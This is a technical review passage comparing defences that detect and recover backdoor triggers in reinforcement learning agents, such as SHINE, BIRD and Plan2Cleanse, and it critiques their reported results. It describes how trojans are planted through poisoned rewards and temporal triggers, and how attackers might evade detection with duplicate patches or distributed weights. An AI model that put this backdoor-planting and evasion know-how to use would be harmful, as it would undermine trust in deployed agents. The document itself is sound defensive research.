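They tested the procedure on 4×4 triggers of four shapes, using 1,000 frames for each, about 10% of which contained the trigger. They also ran it on a clean policy with a trigger inserted into its frames. The table shows the number of votes for the trigger's cell for the trojaned policies, and the most votes received by any cell for the clean policy.

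| Policy | Frames that counted | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square trigger | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Checkerboard trigger | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| Equals-sign trigger | 62 | 44 | 71% |
| Cross trigger | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Clean policy | 18 | 9 | 50% |

The procedure located all four triggers, but many frames produced no vote for the trigger's cell. Assuming each trigger appeared in about 100 frames, the square's cell received a vote in only 14% of them and the checkerboard's in 60%. Inpainting the trigger has no effect on the agent's action when the trigger forces a move that the agent would have made anyway. In other frames, the policy may be so close to switching actions that inpainting any of several cells changes its choice.

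For the clean policy, one of the 49 cells received nine of the 18 votes. That is far more than chance would produce, so that part of the screen probably affects the agent's choice. The published rule accepts a trigger if some frames count and one cell has more votes than any other. It would therefore accept a trigger for the clean policy, which has none, unless a second cell also received nine votes.

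Chen, Chin and colleagues instead reject it because the leading cell did not receive more than half the votes and received votes in fewer than 1% of all frames. The second test leaves little margin, with 0.9% for the clean policy and 1.4% for the square trigger. The shares of votes are further apart, but they come from small samples. If we treat the frames as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 74% for the clean policy and 55% to 82% for the cross. Frames from the same game are often similar, so the real uncertainty is greater. One clean policy is also too few to estimate how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

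The fixed grid is also a weakness because a trigger can cross the border between two cells. Inpainting only one of those cells leaves part of the trigger visible, and that part may be enough to force the action. About 40% of the possible positions for a 4×4 patch in the frame cross at least one border. A defender could reduce this problem by repeating the procedure with the grid shifted by half a cell.

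Even a correct answer locates the trigger only roughly. The cell has 144 pixels and a 4×4 trigger has 16, so treating the whole cell as the trigger gives an F1 of 0.20. Chen, Chin and colleagues use the location to decide when Plan2Cleanse should check the agent's action and possibly replace it, and do not try to reconstruct the trigger's exact shape.

### Sufficient and necessary features

The mask in SHINE looks for features that are sufficient for the action, meaning that the policy still chooses the action when it sees little else. The Atari screening looks for a region that is necessary for it, meaning that the policy changes its mind when the region disappears. With c for a cell, the two conditions are

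π(s ∘ m) ≈ π(s)  and  π(inpaint(s, c)) ≠ π(s).

π stands for the policy's action probabilities in the first and the action it chooses in the second. A single patch that always forces a move satisfies both. The methods can give different results when the trigger is more complicated or when the agent has a reason to take the action even without the trigger.

| Situation | Sufficient features | Cells that change the action |
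|---|---|---|
| One patch forces the action | The patch | The patch's cell |
| Two patches, either of which works alone | At least one patch | None |
| Two patches in different cells, both needed | Both patches | Two |
| A patch that works only when the ball is close | The patch and features showing the ball's position | Probably several |
| A patch that forces what the agent would do anyway | The patch, or the ball and paddle | None |

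The screening discards the frame in every row except the first. An attacker could therefore evade it by planting two copies of a patch, if both were always on screen and either one alone could force the action. SHINE should find at least one copy, but retraining against only that one might leave the other working.

Ordinary objects can also satisfy both conditions. If the agent moves up because the ball is high, the ball's cell may be the only one that changes the action, and the ball and paddle may be sufficient for it. To tell the two apart, both methods rely on a trigger patch staying in one place while the ball moves. Votes for the ball spread over many cells, and a mask shared by all steps would have to include many pixels to follow it. The difference in movement helps less with objects that move little, or when the selected steps all come from similar moments.

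Yuan and colleagues suggest that if an attacker moves the trigger, a separate mask could be learned for each state, using several copies of the observation with random noise added. But separate masks could follow the ball as easily as the trigger, which a shared mask guards against. They could not test the idea properly because their attempts to plant a moving trigger in Pong produced only weak attacks.

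### Blacked-out pixels and the limits of saliency maps

SHINE and the Atari screening are related to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers read too much into such maps. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers and found that only three had further experimental support. For the rest, researchers proposed a reason why a region was highlighted but didn't test it.

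In Breakout, for example, agents often break through one side of the brick wall and send the ball into the space behind it. Saliency maps highlight the gap, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks, and in some tests the ball and paddle too, so that the gap was somewhere else. The map did not highlight the new gap in the same way, so the agent's response depended on the gap's position and not just its presence.

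Atrey and colleagues also changed the score shown on screen in Amidar, a maze game. The agent played worse under all four kinds of change, but the score stayed about as prominent on the saliency map as before. The map correctly indicated that the agent used the displayed score, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do the most harm. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them.

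This criticism applies only partly to trigger recovery. A researcher who claims that an agent aims at gaps has to connect pixels with a strategy, whereas a defender who claims that a patch forces "down" only has to show that the policy chooses "down" because of those pixels. Changing pixels is a suitable way to test this because the patch, unlike a gap in the bricks, is not part of the game. The screening in Plan2Cleanse performs such a test in every frame.

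A second criticism, from Atrey and colleagues, is more serious for SHINE. Blurring or masking an image can produce a frame that the game would never show, and the network may respond to it unpredictably. A mask that keeps 5% of the pixels turns the other 95% black. The policy was never trained on such frames, so its action on them may reveal little about why it acted as it did in the original game. This is why the paddle looked almost as important as the trigger in the four-feature example. Inpainting one of 49 cells replaces about 2% of the frame with plausible pixels, so it should cause fewer of these problems.

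The explanation can also miss a black trigger, because the mask turns dropped pixels black. Suppose the trigger is a black patch on a lighter background. A mask that drops the whole frame leaves the patch's pixels unchanged. The policy may still choose the forced action, in which case nothing in the search favors keeping the trigger's pixels. So the mask equation doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' statement that SHINE's explanation will find an all-black trigger.

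SHINE's remedy applies to a later step, when it masks the recovered trigger during retraining. It replaces the trigger's pixels with average values from the recorded states, and blurs these in case the trigger itself consists of average values. The retrained Pong agents scored 0.725 under a black trigger and 0.727 under one made of average pixels. These scores suggest that SHINE found both triggers, but it would have needed a fill other than black to find the black one reliably. A defender could use the same replacement values when learning the mask.

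The most direct check is to test the explanation with a new intervention, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. A defender can place the recovered patch in new frames where the agent was playing normally and see whether it forces the same action as before. This tests whether the patch is sufficient without blacking out the rest of the screen. Inpainting the patch in the recorded frames then tests whether it is necessary. Both tests work without the planted trigger for comparison but, like the return-drop test, they cannot rule out a natural weakness.

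## How closely recovered patches match the planted ones in Atari

A recovered patch can match the planted one in its pixels, its effect on the policy, or its usefulness for repair, and a match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in the others. Suppose the planted trigger is a white 3×3 square and the search returns the same square two columns to the right. Three of its nine pixels are correct, so its F1 score is 0.33. The policy may still respond strongly to it, because the first layer of a standard Atari network processes 8×8 blocks of pixels. Retraining on the shifted square might teach the agent to ignore both squares, or only the shifted one.

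### Fidelity scores for SHINE and three other methods

Yuan and colleagues measured how closely the triggers recovered by SHINE and three methods for classifiers matched the planted ones. The Atari agents carried targeted trojans triggered by a 3×3 patch. The researchers averaged the scores over three runs.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.936 |
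| FeatureRE | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.896 |
| STRIP | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.811 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.217 | 0.045 |

SHINE has the highest score in every column, but STRIP's scores are hard to interpret. STRIP (Gao et al., 2019) flags suspicious inputs by blending each one with other images and checking whether the network's answer stays the same. It doesn't produce a trigger pattern, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they obtained one. Its scores may instead measure how well it picked out the frames that contained the trigger.

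Neural Cleanse's score of 0.296 in Breakout also seems to conflict with Kiourti and colleagues, who used the same kind of attack and judged the recovered pattern close to the planted patch. The way Neural Cleanse handles stacked frames could explain part of the gap. If it found exactly the right nine pixels but marked them in all four frames of the stack, its F1 score would be 0.40 (precision 1/4, recall 1), even though a person looking at one frame would see a perfect match.

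### The printed formula

Yuan and colleagues say that they report an F1 score based on the following two measures, where T is the recovered trigger, T̂ is the planted one, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the entries:

precision = ‖T − T̂‖₁ / ‖T‖₁,  recall = ‖T − T̂‖₁ / ‖T̂‖₁.

The numerator is the difference between the two triggers, so both measures are zero for a perfect match. Combining them gives

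F1 = 2‖T − T̂‖₁ / (‖T‖₁ + ‖T̂‖₁),

which goes up as the match gets worse and can reach 2. A measure that goes up with the quality of the match is

1 − ‖T − T̂‖₁ / (‖T‖₁ + ‖T̂‖₁).

If every entry is 0 or 1, this equals the ordinary F1 score. The table compares the two for a white 3×3 square on a black background.

| Recovered pattern | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 |
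| One pixel missing | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Right pixels at 80% brightness | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Square shifted by two columns | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Square somewhere else entirely | 2 | 0 |

If Yuan and colleagues had used the printed formula, SHINE's 0.998 in Pong would correspond to a corrected score of only 0.50, and Neural Cleanse's 0.268 would correspond to 0.87. Neural Cleanse would then be the most accurate method in the comparison. That would contradict their conclusions, and they also show SHINE's recovered mask beside the planted one as an example of a faithful match, so they almost certainly computed something else. They may have measured the overlap between the triggers or subtracted each ratio from 1, but the paper does not make clear which.

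The choice of correction makes little difference for scores near 1. Under either one, 0.998 means the total error is less than half a percent of the patch's brightness. The measure must give partial credit for values that are nearly right, because counting pixels as either right or wrong couldn't produce this score. With nine pixels in the patch, one missing pixel lowers F1 to 0.941 and one extra pixel lowers it to 0.947, so a single such mistake in one of three runs would bring the average down to about 0.98.

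If those values are pixel brightnesses, the Pong score of 0.998 implies, under the corrected formula, that at most about one in 250 of the steps selected by SHINE's step-level stage lacked the trigger.

### Other shapes, sizes and numbers of recordings

Yuan and colleagues repeated the Pong test with three trigger shapes in four sizes. The table lists SHINE's fidelity and the retrained agent's score with the trigger present in each case. Before retraining, the agents scored between −0.091 and 0.035.

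| Shape | Measure | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Fidelity | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Square | Score after retraining | 0.728 | 0.548 | 0.818 | 0.712 |
| Cross | Fidelity | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.968 |
| Cross | Score after retraining | 0.686 | 0.582 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Equals sign | Fidelity | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Equals sign | Score after retraining | 0.584 | 0.691 | 0.592 | 0.581 |

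Fidelity falls slightly as the trigger gets larger, and the trigger's shape makes little difference. Even the lowest score, 0.959 for the 6×6 square, is equivalent to at most about three wrong pixels out of 36.

Higher fidelity did not lead to better repairs. The 4×4 square had one of the best fidelity scores but the worst score after retraining, while the 5×5 square had the best score after retraining despite its lower fidelity. Across the 12 triggers, the correlation between fidelity and the retrained agent's score is about −0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few cases. At this level of accuracy, random variation in retraining probably affects the agent's score more than the last few percent of fidelity.

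Fidelity also stayed high with fewer recordings. It was 0.998 with 100 lost episodes, 0.991 with 50 and 0.978 with 20.

### Different patterns, overlapping neurons

Chen, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger BIRD recovers does not always match the planted one. They say BIRD's triggers have higher fidelity than those from Neural Cleanse and Pixel, but the main paper gives no scores. They rely more on the recovered trigger's effect to support BIRD. In the Space Invaders tests described earlier, the return-drop test flagged 33 of 35 trojaned policies, so most of the recovered patterns did almost as much damage as a planted trigger would.

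A patch that exploits a natural weakness in the policy could do the same damage as the planted trigger, so Chen, Guo and colleagues looked for evidence that the recovered and planted triggers work through the same part of the network. They supposed that planting a trojan creates one or more "shortcuts", paths of neurons that lead from the trigger to the bad action. Two patterns that use the same shortcut should activate many of the same neurons, even if they look different. They showed each trigger to a trojaned policy, ranked the neurons by activation, and found that the most active neurons for the two triggers overlapped heavily.

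Some of that overlap would occur with any two patterns, so this result is less informative than it seems. Both triggers cover only a small part of the screen, so the network's input is nearly the same in both cases, and some neurons may be highly active whatever is on the screen. The main paper does not report the overlap for a random patch of the same size or for a frame without a patch, either of which would show how much of the overlap is due to the trojan. Ranking neurons by how much their activation rises when the patch appears would also remove most of the overlap that comes from the game.

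### Repairing a policy with an inexact pattern

BIRD depends more than SHINE on the recovered pattern during retraining, because its defender works in a clean environment and the agent practises only with the recovered trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues found that agents learned to ignore the recovered trigger but often still responded to the planted one. To target the neurons that the two triggers share, they show the recovered trigger to the policy and set the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. They then retrain the whole network with the true reward, while limiting how much its behaviour changes in clean states.

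The table shows results for untargeted trojans in four Atari games. The trigger lowers the score, and the last column gives the share of that loss that BIRD reversed.

| Game | With trigger, after clean retraining | With trigger, after BIRD | Without trigger, after BIRD | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10.6 | 269 | 320 | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 21 | 543 | 529 | 89% |
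| Qbert | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 | 94% |
| Seaquest | 159 | 1,686 | 1,741 | 98% |

The repairs work well in all four games, although the Space Invaders agents' score without the trigger fell from 610 to 529.

To test the reset, Chen, Guo and colleagues retrained the Qbert policies on the same recovered patterns without resetting any neurons. These policies scored 0.0 under the planted trigger, compared with 12,694 with the reset. The difference suggests that the reset is essential, but the zero is strange. The untreated policies scored 150 under the trigger, which is close to what random play earns and is what an untargeted trojan should produce. If retraining had left the trojan in place, the score should have stayed near 150. Either the agents scored zero in every game by doing something worse than random play, such as repeating one useless move, or the entry is a mistake. The table prints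 it as "0.0%", although Qbert has a score and not a win rate, which makes a mistake more likely. The earlier StarCraft result, where retraining without the reset left the win rate very low, is easier to interpret.

The ablation also doesn't show how much the recovered trigger helps in choosing which neurons to reset. The main paper doesn't report resetting 20 random neurons, or the 20 most active ones in ordinary play, and then retraining in the same way. If either worked equally well, the recovered trigger would matter only for retraining.

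An attacker who knows about the reset could try to spread the trojan across many neurons. Chen, Guo and colleagues simulated this in Space Invaders by penalizing large weights while planting the trojan, to prevent any neuron from responding unusually strongly. BIRD still raised the score under the trigger from 170 to 512, while the score without the trigger fell only from 582 to 563. Hiding the trojan this way also weakened it, as the ordinary version cut the score to 19 rather than 170.

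SHINE retrains the agent in the poisoned game, where the planted trigger still appears, so the recovered pattern only has to be accurate enough to tell poisoned frames from clean ones.

The results for the other methods support this. In Pong, STRIP had lower fidelity than FeatureRE (0.853 compared with 0.936), but the agent retrained with STRIP scored 0.624 under the trigger, while the one retrained with FeatureRE scored 0.124. In Breakout, STRIP again had lower fidelity, but its agent scored higher, at 22.32 compared with 15.36. STRIP identifies suspicious frames directly, which is what this kind of retraining needs. However, FeatureRE's fidelity in Pong is roughly what one wrong pixel out of nine would produce. A pattern that accurate should sort most frames correctly, so it is unclear why its agent did so much worse than SHINE's, which scored 0.728.

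Small errors can matter more when a game has no clean frames. Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE in games where the trigger appeared in every frame, so they made imitation clean frames by masking out the recovered trigger. The agents did well with the trigger present, scoring 0.805 in Pong and 30.26 in Breakout. Without it, they scored 20.38 in Breakout, compared with 25.35 when the poisoned game included real clean frames. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to unavoidable errors in the imitation frames.

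Plan2Cleanse uses even less information about the pixels, needing only the trigger's rough location. When it detects a possible attack, it tests alternative moves in a simulator, which takes about 1,000 simulated steps per move in Pong. Chen, Chin and colleagues report that, under 4×4 triggers, agents using this defense scored 0.950 for a square, 0.973 for an equals sign, 0.880 for a checkerboard and 0.787 for a cross. Untreated agents scored between −0.147 and 0.053. A defender with a good simulator can therefore protect an agent without an accurate copy of the patch.

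### Attempts to reproduce the results

Chen, Chin and colleagues wanted to include SHINE in their Atari comparison but could not reach its published performance. They ran the official code with its default configuration, then tried to tune it, and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author about the settings. They give no scores for these attempts and do not say whether the problem was in recovering the trigger or in retraining the agent. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a response.

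The attempt used a different attack from the original experiment and may have used different episode lengths. Chen, Chin and colleagues planted their Atari trojans with SleeperNets, a 2024 attack by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, while Yuan and colleagues used the method of Kiourti and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues report a limit of 2,000 steps per episode, but Chen, Chin and colleagues ended Breakout episodes after 550 steps to match the published scores. These limits would nearly agree if the 2,000 steps are individual game frames, since Atari agents usually act once every four frames.

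SHINE's performance can also change sharply with its settings. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues let retraining move the policy further by raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.05. The score without the trigger fell from 0.734 to 0.333, while the score in the poisoned game hardly changed, at 0.714. This combination is odd because an agent that plays badly without the trigger should also struggle in a poisoned game where most frames don't contain it.

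The tests by Yu and colleagues are more favourable to SHINE, which restored all of the performance lost to ordinary attacks. Because Yu and colleagues had little reason to overstate a rival method's performance, this suggests that SHINE can repair agents outside its developers' own tests, but it does not confirm the fidelity scores.

Chen, Chin and colleagues had more success with BIRD. They also tested Provable Defense, a 2022 method by Bharti and colleagues that uses clean play to filter each observation before it reaches the agent. The table shows the average scores.

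| Defence | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Provable Defense | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

In Pong, where each episode ended at the first point, BIRD's score of 0.960 means the agent won 98% of the points. In Breakout, BIRD restored only about 55% of the score lost to the trigger. If the figures are correct, the rest of the loss comes from damage to the agent's ordinary play, since the agent scored no better without the trigger.

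However, BIRD's scores are the same with and without the trigger, and so are the spreads printed beside them, ±0.016 in Pong and ±0.04 in Breakout. The same is true of Provable Defense. Exact agreement is possible if the defence removes every effect of the trigger and both tests use the same random seeds. This is more plausible for a filter that erases the patch than for a retrained network that still receives the patch as input. Chen, Chin and colleagues may instead have run one test for each defence and entered the result twice. If they ran that test without the trigger, the table contains no evidence that BIRD removed the trojan.

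The trigger's size is also uncertain. Chen, Chin and colleagues say that this comparison used a 3×3 square, but the untreated Pong score, 0.033 ± 0.145, matches the one they list elsewhere for a 4×4 square, not the −0.067 ± 0.046 they list for 3×3. They also did not measure how closely BIRD's recovered patches match the planted ones, so the comparison only tests how useful the recovered patches are for repair.

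Results for the same defence can vary widely between research groups, as tests of Provable Defense show. In Breakout with the trigger present, agents protected by it kept 94% of their original clean score in the test by Chen, Chin and colleagues, 47% in the one by Chen, Guo and colleagues and 11% in the one by Yuan and colleagues. The agents, attacks and episode lengths differed, but Yuan and colleagues used the official code and tried several settings. Because results for one defence in one game vary this much, a single failed attempt to reproduce SHINE is only moderate evidence against it, and the same caution applies to BIRD's strong result in Pong.

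## Recovering triggers that unfold over many steps

A patch trigger is complete in a single frame, but an action-sequence trigger may contain no frame that looks unusual. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a trigger of this kind for an agent that assigns computing jobs to cloud servers. The trigger is a set of conditions on how the incoming data changes from step to step. In one example, the successive values 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 contain the trigger because the second is more than 0.4 above the third, the fourth is more than 0.1 above the third, and so on.

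Each of the four values is ordinary on its own. The trigger depends on the differences between them, which stay the same if 0.1 is added to all four, so it has no fixed values. A search for a pattern to add to single observations therefore cannot find it.

The defender can search over sequences instead, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With 10 choices per step, there are 100 two-step sequences and 10¹⁰ ten-step ones. Trying every ten-step sequence would take almost four months at a thousand per second. With only three levels per joint, the 17-joint humanoid has about 10⁸¹ possible ten-step sequences. The defender also doesn't know the trigger's length, and each extra step multiplies the count again. Guo, Li and colleagues report that the default trigger in Wang, Javed and colleagues' BACKDOORL attack lasts 25 steps, and that the most effective one against ants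 lasts 40.

A defender therefore needs a shortcut. SHINE uses recordings in which the trigger has already appeared. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse look for sequences that do some damage, then refine them.

### Triggers in view and triggers in memory

Some sequences can be partly detected from the current state. For example, a single observation is enough to tell that an opponent is standing still, because its joint velocities are near zero. A policy without memory can respond to the pose, although it cannot directly tell how long the opponent has held it.

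A recurrent policy can. It carries a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has seen, and updates it at every step:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, oₜ),  aₜ ~ π(hₜ),

where oₜ is the current observation. Memory can serve a trojan in two ways. In a 2019 attack by Yang and colleagues, as Yu, Liu and colleagues describe it, the trigger is visible in one observation, and the policy uses memory to keep misbehaving afterwards. In the cloud attack, the policy needs memory to recognize the trigger at all.

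To plant the cloud trojan, the attacker replaces the reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r for a set number of steps after the trigger, so bad choices earn more than good ones. Yu, Liu and colleagues limited both the trigger and its effect to ten steps, because their type of recurrent network has difficulty retaining information for longer. They report an average attack success rate of 97.5%. The false rewards stay within the normal range, so a search for unusually high predicted return, like BIRD's, may get little signal even if it can represent the trigger sequence.

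Memory also complicates a search that returns to an earlier point in the game to try a different move. Chen, Chin and colleagues treat the trojaned policy as a function of the current state, which includes whether the trigger is active. For a recurrent policy, that state must also include h. A defender with black-box access may be unable to reset h, and would then have to replay the sequence from the start for each attempt.

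### Averaging an opponent's poses

In the MuJoCo games, fixed entries of the observation describe the opponent's position and movement. Yuan and colleagues point out that a trigger performed by the opponent therefore always affects the same entries, whatever the movement. This lets a defender treat the trigger much like a patch, and BIRD does so using a pattern with no time index. Such a pattern can represent a pose but not the order of several moves, and BIRD's F1 score for detecting trojans in You-Shall-Not-Pass was only 0.667.

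SHINE keeps the order. It selects a continuous stretch of L steps from each episode where the trigger seems to be present, lines these stretches up and averages the masked observations at each position:

s̄ₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ s̃ₗ⁽ⁱ⁾,  l = 1, …, L,

where i runs over the N episodes. The recovered trigger is this sequence of average observations. The table shows how closely it matched the planted one, along with the victim's win rates before and after retraining. "Direct" means retraining without a recovered trigger.

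| Game | Fidelity (F1) | Trigger, before | Trigger, direct | Trigger, SHINE | No trigger, before | No trigger, SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.930 | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.973 | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.981 | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

In all three games, SHINE restored at least 95% of the win rate lost to the trigger and did much better than direct retraining. The fidelity scores are less informative because the planted trigger consisted of standing still for a few steps. These steps look much alike, so the average comes out right even if SHINE aligns the stretches it averages badly.

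A moving trigger would be harder to recover. Suppose the opponent swings a joint between +1 and −1 at every step. If half of the selected stretches start one step late, their average is zero throughout, and SHINE would recover a trigger in which the joint never moves. Yuan and colleagues did not test a trigger like this in the two-player games. Yu, Yin and colleagues list sequential triggers with spatial or temporal dependence among those that defeat methods relying on a trigger's pattern.

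Yuan and colleagues also do not explain how they turned average observations into actions to compare with the planted ones. If standing still means a control value of zero at every joint, their recall formula for patches would divide by zero, so they must have measured the match differently. If their score mainly measured whether the method found the opponent's entries in the observation, it would be high for any trigger the opponent performed.

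### Training an opponent to find the trigger

PolicyCleanse needs no recordings of the trigger. Guo, Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a probing opponent against the suspect policy, or victim, which stays fixed. The opponent first acts for 10 steps in the humanoid games or 40 in the ant race, and earns the negative of the victim's reward. It then stays still for 50 steps while the method adds up the victim's rewards. If the victim falls, or does unusually badly in the ant race, the opponent gets the reward for a win. Otherwise it gets the penalty for a loss.

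The method includes a waiting period because a triggered agent takes time to fail. In tests, the rewards of failing and normal agents differed clearly only after about 40 steps. But if the opponent waits by standing still, and standing still is the trigger, as it was in SHINE's tests, the waiting period could itself activate the trojan. The method might then attribute the failure to whatever the opponent did beforehand. It would still detect the trojan but could return the wrong sequence as the trigger.

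Guo, Li and colleagues tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game, with a different random trigger in each trojaned agent. The search for a trigger could fail from one starting point and succeed from another, so they repeated it with different random seeds. With at least three seeds per agent, they found a trigger in every trojaned agent and none in the clean ones. These tests are much larger than the BIRD tests that used five clean policies.

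The search also found longer triggers more often than shorter ones. If it had to reproduce the whole planted sequence, longer triggers should have been far harder to find. The result suggests that a trojaned agent responds to many sequences besides the planted one.

### The tree search in Plan2Cleanse

Chen, Chin and colleagues search over sequences directly, without training an opponent. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is a move the opponent could make there. The search repeats the following steps:

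1. Start from the current state and follow branches already in the tree until reaching a node to expand.
2. Choose a new opponent move at that node.
3. Simulate the move together with the victim's response, and record the negative of the victim's reward, r⁽⁻⁾.
4. Play on to the end of the search depth, which is 10 steps for humanoids and 60 for ants, and add up the later negated rewards with the usual discount.
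5. Pass the result back up the tree, so that every earlier move on the path gets credit for it.

At the end, the method takes the highest-scoring sequences, replays them and keeps those that reliably cause the failure.

Joint controls are continuous, so the search cannot list every possible move in step 2. With probability ω, it picks a move uniformly at random from the full range. Otherwise it picks from the Voronoi cell of the best move tried so far at that node, which is the set of moves closer to that move than to any other tried. Suppose a single joint's control runs from −1 to 1, the search has tried −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, and 0.7 did the most damage. Its cell runs from 0.4, halfway to the nearest other move, to 1. If the next pick is 0.5 and does more damage, the new cell runs from 0.3 to 0.6. Picks from the cell narrow the search to the damaging region, while picks from the full range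 keep it exploring elsewhere.

Step 5 uses what the authors call a max-backup:

Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ⁽⁻⁾ + γ · max Q̂(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁),

where Q̂ is the estimated damage and the maximum is over the next moves already tried. Most tree searches average over what follows a move, but an average would hide a rare trigger. Suppose one first move has ten continuations, of which one does 50 points of damage and nine do none, while every continuation of another move does 8 points. Averages of 5 and 8 favour the second move. Maximums of 50 and 8 favour the first, which is the one that leads to the trigger.

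However, a maximum also preserves lucky results. If the victim stumbles once by chance, the sequence keeps its high score, which is why the replay matters.

The replayed sequence must also pass the acceptance rule for its environment. A humanoid victim must fall, which the method detects as a sudden drop in the height of its centre of mass. In the ant race, the damage must exceed the median for random sequences by more than four scaled median absolute deviations. (The printed rule divides by the deviation and then compares the result with a threshold that has not been divided, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

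The search has an advantage over enumeration only if part of a trigger already worsens the policy's performance. If a trojan responded only to one exact ten-step sequence, the first nine steps would give the search no guidance. Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it with different seeds. Trojans like those in BACKDOORL are easier to find, since their victims lost more often even after a shortened trigger.

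### Success rates and search costs

Chen, Chin and colleagues trained ten trojaned policies per environment by imitation, using 2,000 normal and 500 poisoned episodes. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a particular limb, and others were random stretches of actions. The table shows the share of 500 seeds in which each method found at least one valid trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile phone network, where the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements that one phone sends to a policy controlling the network's connections. The labels "high", "moderate" and "minimal" describe how readily the trojan responds to its trigger.

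| Environment | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Phone network, high | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Phone network, moderate | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Phone network, minimal | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

Plan2Cleanse has the highest rate in every row except one, where PolicyCleanse is slightly ahead. The humanoid result is the most convincing, because random search almost always fails there. In the ant race, training an opponent with PolicyCleanse did no better than random search within 1,000 episodes. It may have needed more episodes. Chen, Chin and colleagues note that the original PolicyCleanse tests reached 80% with humanoids after 3,000.

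These are success rates per search, and a defender can run several searches on the same policy. If the searches succeeded independently, three random searches would find a trigger in about 93% of trojaned ant policies. They are probably not independent, since random search had a spread of ±0.235 in the ant race, which may mean some policies were much harder than others.

The random search results also indicate that a sequence can differ greatly from the planted one and still count as a trigger. If each episode tests one sequence and all have the same chance of success, about one random sequence in 1,100 counts as a trigger for the ants and one in 33,000 for the humanoids. By comparison, the chance of matching a planted ten-step humanoid sequence to within a tenth of the control range at all 170 values is about 10⁻¹¹⁹. Random search can succeed only because the acceptance rule and the trojaned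 policy both allow such large differences.

Plan2Cleanse also used fewer simulated steps per trigger:

| Environment | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 46 | 765 |
| Ant | 384 | 1,296 |

The average of 46 steps seems too low to be the number needed to find the first trigger. That is fewer than five ten-step sequences, and the search begins with random guesses, which for humanoids succeed about once in 33,000 attempts. The average may instead be the total number of steps divided by the number of triggers found. Once the search has found one trigger, it samples nearby moves and may find many more in few additional steps, which would lower the average.

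### Sparse rewards and clean policies

A search guided by the victim's reward could fail in games that give no reward until the end. Chen, Chin and colleagues tested this by setting every reward to zero except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Over 30 seeds, the success rate stayed close to 1 for both ants and humanoids.

This is better than might be expected from such short searches, because a ten-step search receives a signal from the final reward only if the game can end within ten steps or the rollout continues beyond them. The fall test may instead have guided the search, since the authors say a defender can use their detection rules as alternative rewards. In that case, the sparse game reward would hardly matter for humanoids. Either way, a defender should not assume that the method works without an intermediate signal.

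Besides searching clean policies, they checked for false alarms in two other ways. They ran trojaned policies without any trigger, and these never met the acceptance rule, so the policies were not simply failing on their own. They also added random noise to the rewards and recorded no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 per episode, which would give a false alarm rate of up to 3% over a search of 1,000 episodes.

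### The planted sequence or another way to fail

A sequence that makes a trojaned agent fall may differ from the attacker's, so Guo, Li and colleagues call the sequences they recovered "pseudo triggers". In their visual comparison, the recovered actions looked close to the planted ones in several games, but the pictures showed only the last step of each sequence. In the ant race, the planted trigger lay on the boundary between normal actions and the recovered ones. The researchers left recovering identical triggers to future work.

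In each environment, Chen, Chin and colleagues measured how closely one planted sequence matched 100 recovered ones and 100 sequences of normal play by a clean policy. They used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sequences' values, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

| Sequences compared | Ant, L1 | Ant, L2 | Humanoid, L1 | Humanoid, L2 |
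|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted and recovered | 4.515 | 1.884 | 8.857 | 2.512 |
| Planted and clean play | 5.621 | 2.384 | 12.745 | 3.703 |
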